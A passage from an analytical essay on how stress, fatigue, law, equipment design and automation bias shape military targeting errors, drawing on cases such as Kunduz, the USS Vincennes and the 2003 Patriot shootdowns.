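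Marshall reported that the share of men who fired rose to 55 percent in Korea, and his admirers credited the training he had recommended. Jordan (2002) attributes the rise to extra machine guns and changes in how the Army organised its units. Some soldiers surely froze or hid, in this war and others, but nobody knows how many, and Marshall's percentages are not a sound basis for an estimate.

### Anger, grief and the treatment of civilians

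A soldier can see a situation clearly and still act badly. The Army looked for this in Iraq with its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team survey (MHAT IV), the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. The team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006 and questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008).

Wood (2007) reports in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. According to Human Rights First's *Statement on U.S. Military Mental Health Report*, 17 percent of each group would have treated all non-combatants as insurgents. More than a third of the troops accepted torture if it would save a comrade's life.

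About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, which the survey defined as stealing from them, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives higher figures for the soldiers in the same survey, of whom 13 percent had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 percent had hit or kicked someone unnecessarily. Only 36 percent said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 percent would do so for injuring or killing an innocent one.

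Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said that anger was a normal reaction in troops who had seen friends killed, and that those with such thoughts had not acted on them. She may have been thinking of torture, but if she meant mistreatment in general, the survey contradicts her second claim.

The real rate could be higher or lower than the reported one. The answers were anonymous, which encourages honesty, but nobody checked them against events. Soldiers also had to judge for themselves whether they had acted "when it was not necessary", and one who kicked a prisoner in a rage may still believe he had to.

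Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to report hitting or kicking a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Warner and colleagues later surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade to test whether psychological injury causes such abuse. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder had about four times the odds of reporting mistreatment, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other differences between soldiers.

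Combat itself remained a strong predictor. Each additional combat experience, such as coming under fire or handling human remains, raised the odds of mistreating civilians by about 7 percent, so ten more would roughly double them. Veterans often describe an uncontrollable rage after the death of a close comrade, which would fit this pattern. But soldiers who see more fighting may also meet more civilians in tense situations, and so have more chances to mistreat them. Only 28 soldiers in this analysis reported mistreatment, too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

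The soldiers' conduct also seems to have depended on their leaders. The 421 had all taken the same training, in which officers and sergeants used film clips to discuss the treatment of civilians with their own troops. Three months later, 5 percent reported unnecessary damage to property, compared with 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers surveyed in the brigade before the training. The drop is more impressive because the later group had seen more of several kinds of combat. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, which could be chance. Commanders had also just told everyone what they expected, so some soldiers may have changed their answers more than their behaviour.

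## How have policy and law made allowance for soldiers' limits?

US policy has long assumed that tired and frightened people will make mistakes. The Department of Defense limits how long some of them work, designs equipment to suit them, issues orders that narrow their decisions, and screens and pairs the people who handle nuclear weapons. When a mistake kills the wrong people, the law judges those responsible largely by what they knew at the time. These rules can make mistakes rarer but not rule them out, because they leave the decision to use force with a person.

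### Rest, rotation and stimulants

In the Second World War, the US Army kept infantry divisions at the front for long periods and sent in individual replacements for the dead and wounded. John Appel and Gilbert Beebe reported in a 1946 study for the Army that the British thought their riflemen lasted about 400 days in combat, roughly twice the American estimate. British officers attributed this endurance to their practice of pulling men out for four days' rest after 12 days or less in the line, while Americans often stayed in for 20 to 30 days or longer.

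The Army began sending individual soldiers home from Korea in 1951, under a points system that favoured front-line troops, and in Vietnam it set a standard tour of 12 months. A fixed tour gave each man a date to look forward to, but units kept losing experienced men and replacing them with men the others did not know. Tours can also be extended when troops are short, as in 2007, when the Department of Defense lengthened Army tours in Iraq and Afghanistan from 12 months to 15.

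Aircrews have firmer protection against fatigue. The Air Force's Manual 11-202, Volume 3, normally requires that they have 12 hours off duty before a flight, including the chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep, and limits how long they can then be on duty. An infantry platoon under attack could not follow such a rule.

The main policy for soldiers who are already struggling is Department of Defense Instruction 6490.05, *Maintenance of Psychological Health in Military Operations* (2011). It requires every service to run a combat and operational stress control programme and to train leaders to recognise stress reactions in their units and themselves. The instruction treats these reactions as consequences of severe strain, not as mental disorders.

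Suppose a sergeant who has barely slept for three days begins to shake and forget orders. A medic or another soldier gives "psychological first aid", a name the department prefers because it carries less stigma than "treatment". The sergeant then rests and eats in the unit or as near to it as possible. Army doctrine calls for a short stay, usually one to three days, and for telling the sergeant to expect to recover and return to duty. If the sergeant shows signs of a disorder, a licensed clinician has to make the diagnosis.

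This approach serves both the sergeant's health and the unit's strength, and the two aims can conflict. The instruction defines stress control partly as action to "conserve fighting strength" and return people to duty. It sets no number of hours awake or days in combat after which someone must stop making decisions about lethal force. A commander who sees that a gunner is exhausted still has to weigh that against leaving the gun unmanned.

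Stimulants are a substitute for rest when a mission can't be delayed. Caffeine restored some of the vigilance that Navy SEAL trainees had lost in "Hell Week", and the Air Force has also given some pilots dextroamphetamine, the "go pill", on long flights. On 17 April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, and killed four of them. He had taken go pills, and his lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired his judgment. The Air Force rejected that explanation. This one case can't settle whether the drug was to blame, because Schmidt was also on a long night mission and said he believed that people on the ground were shooting at him and his flight leader.

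Most troops still don't get enough sleep. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the problem in *Military Readiness* (2024). The Department of Defense recommends at least seven hours of sleep a day, but for over a decade its own surveys have found that most service members get six or fewer. In an Army survey, just over a third of active-duty soldiers reported seven hours or more, according to *GAO Urges More Efforts to Combat Troops' Fatigue*, an article from the Association of the United States Army.

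GAO also questioned people in tiring jobs, including pilots, mechanics and the officers who operate nuclear missiles. Some reported nearly hitting another aircraft or falling asleep at work. The respondents were not a representative sample, so their answers can't show how often this happens.

GAO concluded that nobody in the department had enough authority over the problem of fatigue. The services had run nearly 130 research projects on fatigue between 2017 and 2023, and 48 of them studied wearable devices, many of the same type or even the same model. GAO made nine recommendations and had closed seven as implemented by February 2026. Each service now has an office responsible for fatigue, and a working group advises a senior health official. In the two recommendations still open, GAO asks the department to list all its fatigue research and use the list to reduce duplication.

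These are mostly organisational changes. A 2021 study by the department's researchers had gone further and proposed duty schedules that would ensure eight hours of sleep, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon needs to wake up on troops' lack of sleep, watchdog says* (2024). GAO closed its recommendation about that study after officials wrote a paper describing how they had acted on it. That is evidence of a response, but GAO's update includes no new figures on how long troops sleep.

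### Equipment that suits its users

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots sometimes raised their wheels by mistake just after landing. The cockpit design was part of the cause of these seemingly careless accidents. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the B-17's wheel control was next to a nearly identical one for the wing flaps. He put a small rubber wheel on the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control so that a tired pilot could tell them apart by touch.

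The Department of Defense now calls this kind of work human systems integration. Under Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, the managers of a weapons programme must plan for the people who will operate and maintain the system, including how many are needed, what skills and training they must have, how much work they can handle and what dangers they will face. This planning must begin early in the programme, when a designer can still move a switch on a drawing in minutes and avoid the slow, expensive work of moving it in 500 finished vehicles.

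A design standard called MIL-STD-1472 turns the general duty into detailed criteria for things such as lettering size, display layout, alarm volume and the protection of important switches against accidental use. Risser and Lacson (2015) list it alongside a companion standard, MIL-STD-46855, on the human engineering work that a programme requires. A designer who followed these standards for a missile launcher would make the launch control hard to confuse with any other, put a guard over it and show the launcher's state plainly. A clear warning that "ready" would let the system fire might have helped the Patriot officer in Iraq.

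A contractor has to follow MIL-STD-1472 only if the contract requires it, and programme managers who are late or over budget may be tempted to cut human engineering work. Tests can also make a design look better than it is if rested users try it in a quiet room. The department has adopted a civilian scale of nine "human readiness levels", which rates how far a system is ready for people to use, much as an older scale rates its technology. Even an excellent display can't give a Phalanx operator more time to decide. After one of its cruisers shot down an airliner in 1988, the Navy also studied how to train crews to make decisions under stress.

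### Orders that settle part of the question beforehand

Commanders can reduce how much soldiers have to work out under stress. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American troops carried a card with rules that required "positive identification" before they fired, defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. Soldiers who lacked that certainty were supposed to ask the next commander up. The rules made clear that suspicion was not enough, but soldiers still had to decide what counted as reasonable certainty.

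Air-defence crews receive simpler instructions through the three weapons control states that joint doctrine (Joint Publication 3-01) gives commanders. Each state sets out what a crew should do about an aircraft it cannot identify.

| Order | What the crew may shoot at | An aircraft that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The crew may shoot |
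| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | The crew may not shoot |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, unless in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew may not shoot without such an order |

The right of self-defence remains in force under all three.

The orders change how readily a crew shoots, but not how well it tells friend from enemy. Under a stricter order, the soldier who shoots 93 of 100 enemies and 31 of 100 friends might shoot 69 enemies and 7 friends, with d′ still equal to 2. The stricter order would save 24 friends and let through 24 more enemies. That is a good exchange when friendly aircraft are common and enemy ones are rare, but not for a ship under missile attack. The advantage of the system is that a commander can make this choice at headquarters, with more time and usually less fear than the crew.

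An order such as "weapons tight" fails when the crew misidentifies the target. A crew that has mistaken an airliner for a bomber will believe it is obeying the order. The exception for self-defence is the other weak point, because the person who feels threatened decides whether it applies. At Tarnak Farm, a controller told Schmidt to hold fire. Seconds later, Schmidt announced that he was attacking in self-defence, and he dropped the bomb.

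### Screening and pairing people for nuclear duty

The Department of Defense is far more careful about who handles a nuclear weapon than about who carries a rifle. Its manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), covers everyone from bomber pilots and missile crews to the crane operators who move the weapons. It classes the pilots' and missile crews' positions as "critical" and the crane operators' as "controlled", a lower category. Cooks and clerks without access to the weapons need no certification.

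A certifying official interviews each candidate in person and reviews the candidate's security investigation and personnel file, while medical staff review the health records. Candidates also take drug tests. They must show sound judgment, emotional stability and the ability to work in emergencies. After certifying candidates, the official must keep observing them, and everyone in the programme must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's.

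If a problem such as the stress of a failing marriage or a prescribed drug that causes drowsiness might impair a missile officer's work, the certifying official must decide whether to temporarily suspend the officer from nuclear duties. A suspension can last up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. It does not by itself start the process of permanent removal, so the officer has less reason to hide the problem. Instruction 6490.05 contains no comparable procedure for taking a soldier off a machine gun because of short-term stress.

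The programme works together with the two-person rule, which, with a few exceptions, requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. The manual forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification. Under a newer policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), people with access to secret information about how someone might set off a weapon without authority may not join a two-person team that has access to one.

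Having two people do a check helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each overlooks an error once in 100 times, and their lapses are independent, both will overlook it once in 10,000. But if two officers are exhausted at the end of the same night shift, each might overlook one error in five. Both would then overlook one in 25, if their lapses were otherwise unrelated.

People can also fail together through habit. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people responsible for checking the missiles had not done so properly, and the Air Force did not discover the error for about 36 hours. The Department of Defense acknowledges this kind of limit in its 2024 policy, which defines "prevent" as minimizing the chance of an event, without absolute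 assurance.

The same policy gives the president sole authority to use nuclear weapons. The reliability programme covers the department's personnel and contractors, so it does not screen the president. The president also does not need a second person's agreement to order a launch.

### What the law forgives

In late October 1944, as a German army retreated from Finland into northern Norway, its commander, Lothar Rendulic, ordered his troops to destroy all the houses in the region and force out the inhabitants. He argued at his trial that this was necessary to slow an expected Soviet advance, but the advance never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the destruction but convicted him of other crimes. The judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and held that even if his judgment was wrong, it was not criminal.

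Lawyers now call this approach the Rendulic Rule, which forbids judging a battlefield decision by facts that emerged only afterwards. Nobuo Hayashi co-edited a book on the case and summarises its findings in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy. Historians found that Rendulic had thought some destruction necessary, but probably not the devastation of the whole region. That plan came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi official who governed occupied Norway, and Hitler approved it on 28 October. The prosecutors did not press Rendulic on the difference, and the judges largely accepted his account.

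So Rendulic, the rule's most famous beneficiary, may not have made an honest mistake. The rule has still survived because its reasoning is sound. A commander can't act on information that nobody has. Hayashi and his colleagues add that modern law requires a mistake to be reasonable as well as honest. A commander who could have checked a report but didn't bother fails that test, even if the belief was sincere.

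The *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), which the Department of Defense updated in July 2023, emphasizes good faith. Commanders must presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains. The earlier text resisted such a presumption and warned that fighters might exploit it by hiding among civilians, which would put more civilians in danger, according to another Lieber Institute commentary on the revision. The new text also includes a section on feasible precautions to verify a target. When the department announced the changes, it stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment.

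The manual's wording still leaves a gap because it does not say that the information must be what was "reasonably" available, as a third Lieber Institute commentary notes. An officer might approve a strike using yesterday's map while a newer one that marks a school is on a desk in the next room. The strike might meet the standard if "available" means what the officer had, but it would not if the word includes what the officer could have obtained by asking. The duty to take feasible precautions should cover this case, but what counts as "feasible" is also a matter of judgment.

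*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* proposes a more demanding test of whether a targeting decision was reasonable. The commander should fairly evaluate the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainty and the other possible explanations. This would work well for a strike that a headquarters plans over several days, but a patrol under fire could do very little of it.

In a criminal trial, the defence of mistake of fact makes a similar allowance. Under Rule 916(j) of the US military's Rules for Courts-Martial, an honest mistake is a defence if the offence requires a specific intent or knowledge of a particular fact. If the offence requires only general intent, the mistake must also be reasonable. A soldier who carelessly but sincerely mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle might therefore escape the most serious charge and still face a lesser one. The statute of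 the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, also allows the defence. Hayashi argues that the court should accept it only for reasonable mistakes, so that nobody benefits from deliberately avoiding the truth.

### The hospital at Kunduz

All of these allowances applied on 3 October 2015, when an American AC-130 gunship supporting US Special Forces and their Afghan partners attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to MSF.

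General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the first errors at a press briefing that November. The Special Forces had been fighting for nearly five days and nights. The gunship's crew thought troops needed urgent help, so they took off more than an hour early, without the usual briefing or the list of places they must not strike. In flight, the aircraft's electronic links failed. The crew then believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved several miles away, which made the targeting system less accurate.

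The ground force sent the correct coordinates, but the aircraft's system pointed to an open field. The crew looked nearby for a building that fitted the description they had heard over the radio, and the hospital generally matched it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. When the aircraft came closer, the system lined up with the right building, but by Campbell's account the crew remained fixed on the physical description and did not rely on the coordinates. After an exchange with the ground force, they overruled the system and turned their weapons back to the hospital.

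About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base, which could still have stopped the attack. Staff there had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice that the coordinates matched.

The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., according to the US Central Command memo *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. MSF staff began calling American officials at about 2:19. Their messages passed through several levels of command, and at first nobody was sure who was firing on the hospital. The Special Forces commander had the power to stop the attack throughout, but did not at first know what was happening. Once the commander understood, he halted the attack at about 2:38, some 19 minutes after the first call.

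The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. MSF had given American officials the right coordinates, and staff had entered them correctly in the no-strike database. The investigators also noted that the hospital had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could easily see at night. They blamed human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures. CENTCOM (2016) added that fatigue and a high pace of operations had contributed. An initial statement in November had been blunter, calling the error "avoidable", according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016).

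Commanders disciplined 16 service members, including a general, for the hospital attack and brought no criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six were sent to counselling and two to retraining. CENTCOM's account also mentions boards to decide whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

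### Does the standard excuse avoidable errors?

Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Courthouse News reported that John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong" and the lack of prosecutions "inexplicable". MSF had already found the November report "shocking".

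Sifton has a good legal point. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Finding no war crime was also not enough to justify the decision not to prosecute, because US military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty and treats a killing through culpable negligence as involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors could have considered these charges without having to prove that anyone intended to hit a hospital. It is harder to say whether anyone's conduct was bad enough for a conviction, because much of the evidence is classified.

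Central Command responded that experienced commanders, advised by military lawyers, had weighed the unintentional errors against the equipment failures and chosen administrative penalties. There is also a broader case for leniency. People who expect prison for an honest mistake have a strong reason to conceal it, and investigators need their cooperation to prevent the next one. The threat of prosecution might also make a crew hesitate when troops on the ground really are about to die. Campbell found violations at Kunduz, so the legal standard did not clear everyone involved. The leniency came later, when commanders chose the penalties.

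This reply is convincing for someone who had seconds to decide and no means of checking, but much weaker for the organisation that put them in that position. The crew had left without the no-strike list, and the staff at Bagram, who had it, failed to compare two sets of coordinates. If investigators judge each person only by what that person knew, they may find many small, forgivable errors and nobody responsible for their combined effect. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Hayashi makes a related point about drone operators, who can hardly check every source behind a target. Whether their belief is reasonable may depend on how officials higher up chose the target. The same problem arises when software recommends the target.

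The changes after Kunduz dealt with this better than the penalties did. According to CENTCOM, commanders gave extra training to more than 9,000 people, verified the coordinates of MSF's sites and gave MSF's leaders a direct line to the American command centre. They also had the no-strike list loaded into aircraft systems before take-off, to reduce the need for messages in flight. That makes the same mistake less likely and raises the legal standard for the next crew, who would find it much harder to argue that they had no way of knowing.

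## What happens when people under stress supervise automated weapons?

Crews under stress have shot down civilian and friendly aircraft with automated weapons that they were supervising and could have stopped. In 1988 sailors aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes reported that an aircraft was diving towards them, misreading their Aegis system, which correctly showed it climbing. The ship shot down the aircraft, which was an airliner. In 2003 crews of the Army's Patriot system shot down friendly aircraft after trusting its reports of missiles that did not exist. They had little time, training or reason to doubt the system.

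### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

In the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked an American warship, USS Stark. The Navy had since reminded its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before defending their ships. Intelligence officers had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July and reported that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines also used.

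On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shootdown. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | What happened on the Vincennes |
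|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detected the airliner |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reported a military identification code, and the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship told its superiors that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending |
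| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard |

The crew's first serious mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio signals, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner was sending an ordinary civilian code. An operator had pointed a separate code reader at it during take-off, but the reader did not follow the aircraft automatically. It stayed set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed the military code it read to the airliner, although the ship's main computer never recorded such a code for the flight.

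A sailor also checked the airline timetable but overlooked Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable involved two time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, but the pilot was busy climbing and probably wasn't monitoring the emergency channel. When an officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

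Meanwhile, one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats, throwing books and loose equipment across the combat information centre, where the crew followed the battle. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence, whose only training for the role had been on the job, repeatedly pressed buttons that did not work because he had not selected a weapon.

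The petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, but his console showed a steady climb. Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered whether the petty officer had simply read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling as it approached, instead of its altitude.

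The tapes contain signs of another possible mix-up. The airliner's first track number, 4474, had passed to a different aircraft about 110 miles away, which was flying at 448 knots. Someone on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The ship later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner was doing about 385. Fogarty found no confusion of track numbers in the data link between ships, but someone could still have read the wrong track's data.

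Rogers could not easily catch the mistake. He was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude. He relied on an air-defence adviser, who passed on the shouted reports without checking the correct altitude on his own console. The adviser said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other people also believed the aircraft was descending, but it isn't clear that they concluded this independently.

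Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct report would have changed the outcome, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles and decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, which supports Crist's view. But the aircraft was also approaching the range at which Rogers thought his defences would become less effective, so the timing is consistent with both views.

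The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and saw it climb. Some of the crew thought it was a civilian flight, and an officer judged it no threat to the Sides and turned his attention elsewhere. The Sides' crew had an easier task, since nobody was attacking their ship and the aircraft was not heading towards it. Still, the comparison suggests that expectation and stress did more harm on the Vincennes than a lack of data.

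Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Pentagon officials did fault an officer for failing to verify information he passed to the captain, but a Department of Defense memorandum ordered that an administrative censure be withdrawn.

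Aegis had the correct altitude, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. But Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and its designers had made mistakes easier by leaving altitude off the shared screens and letting the code reader lose its target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.

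The battery crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the airmen no warning. The battery could not use a simpler code that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They fired at the Tornado and killed both British airmen.

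British investigators found that the computer's criteria were too broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The crew had followed their rules of engagement and trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

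Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was launched. But on 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Official and expert accounts of this incident differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery did too. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

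John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later assessed the shootdowns for the Army, gives a different account. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", which accidentally triggered the shot because a battery was in automatic mode. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

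In both accounts, the crews trusted a false track. Hawley's account explains what fooled the operators, which Central Command's summary did not, and it fits how the automatic mode worked. If he is right, nobody deliberately decided to fire, and the second look failed because lifting the safeguard also launched the missile. If Central Command is right, people did order the launch, but they relied on reports that they wrongly treated as confirming one another.

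That trust was especially dangerous because real targets were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose a system recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. It would produce about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

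Patriot did better than this hypothetical system, but the same arithmetic applied. The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

There had been other warnings. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a test in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley had described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, after the Army returned from the Gulf War with what he considered unwarranted faith in the automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

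Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. He adds that officials have sometimes accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement for "positive human control". The Patriot operators were formally on the loop, but their training had given them few grounds for using their veto.

### Why supervisors miss errors

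Hawley's assessment began with a general's question about how to establish vigilance in a job that is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War. In a British experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They were in no danger and had no other work to do, but they missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second.

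A reliable machine can make the problem worse. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people operated a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. They apparently stopped checking a machine that behaved consistently, as a Patriot crew might after weeks without a false alarm.

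Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine gives no alert, or to act on a wrong alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors among students in a simulated cockpit in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). When an automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

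In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore lead some operators to trust AI too much.

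In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of enemies and civilians and asked them to choose whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. Participants reversed most of the choices the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

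These participants were civilians in no danger, so we can't use the percentages to predict how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. A real operator may also be right to defer to a machine that is usually better than a person. But the experiments make it hard to blame the Patriot shootdowns on unusually careless soldiers, because ordinary people over-trusted machines even without the pressure of combat.

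Automation bias explains less of what happened on the Vincennes. The operator accepted the code reader's output too readily, but the adviser trusted people over the computer. The AC-130 crew at Kunduz similarly overruled a targeting system that had found the right building. Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines would not have prevented either attack, and might have made such errors more likely.

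### What the Navy learned from the Vincennes

Fogarty recommended a study of stress among the crews of modern warships, and Crowe suggested that the large screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected its main results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

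One group of researchers trained crews to volunteer information, correct one another's mistakes and review their own performance honestly after each exercise. Officers also practised looking for evidence against their first explanation. On the Vincennes, this might have meant asking why an attacking F-14 would be climbing.

Another group designed displays, including a prototype that showed each aircraft's recent changes in height and speed so that officers did not have to remember earlier readings. It also listed the evidence for and against treating each aircraft as a threat. In simulator tests, training improved teamwork, and the displays helped officers keep track of the most important aircraft. But the simulators could not reproduce the fear of a real attack, and the tests could not show how long the benefits would last in the fleet.

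In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second one. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the ships earlier that night.

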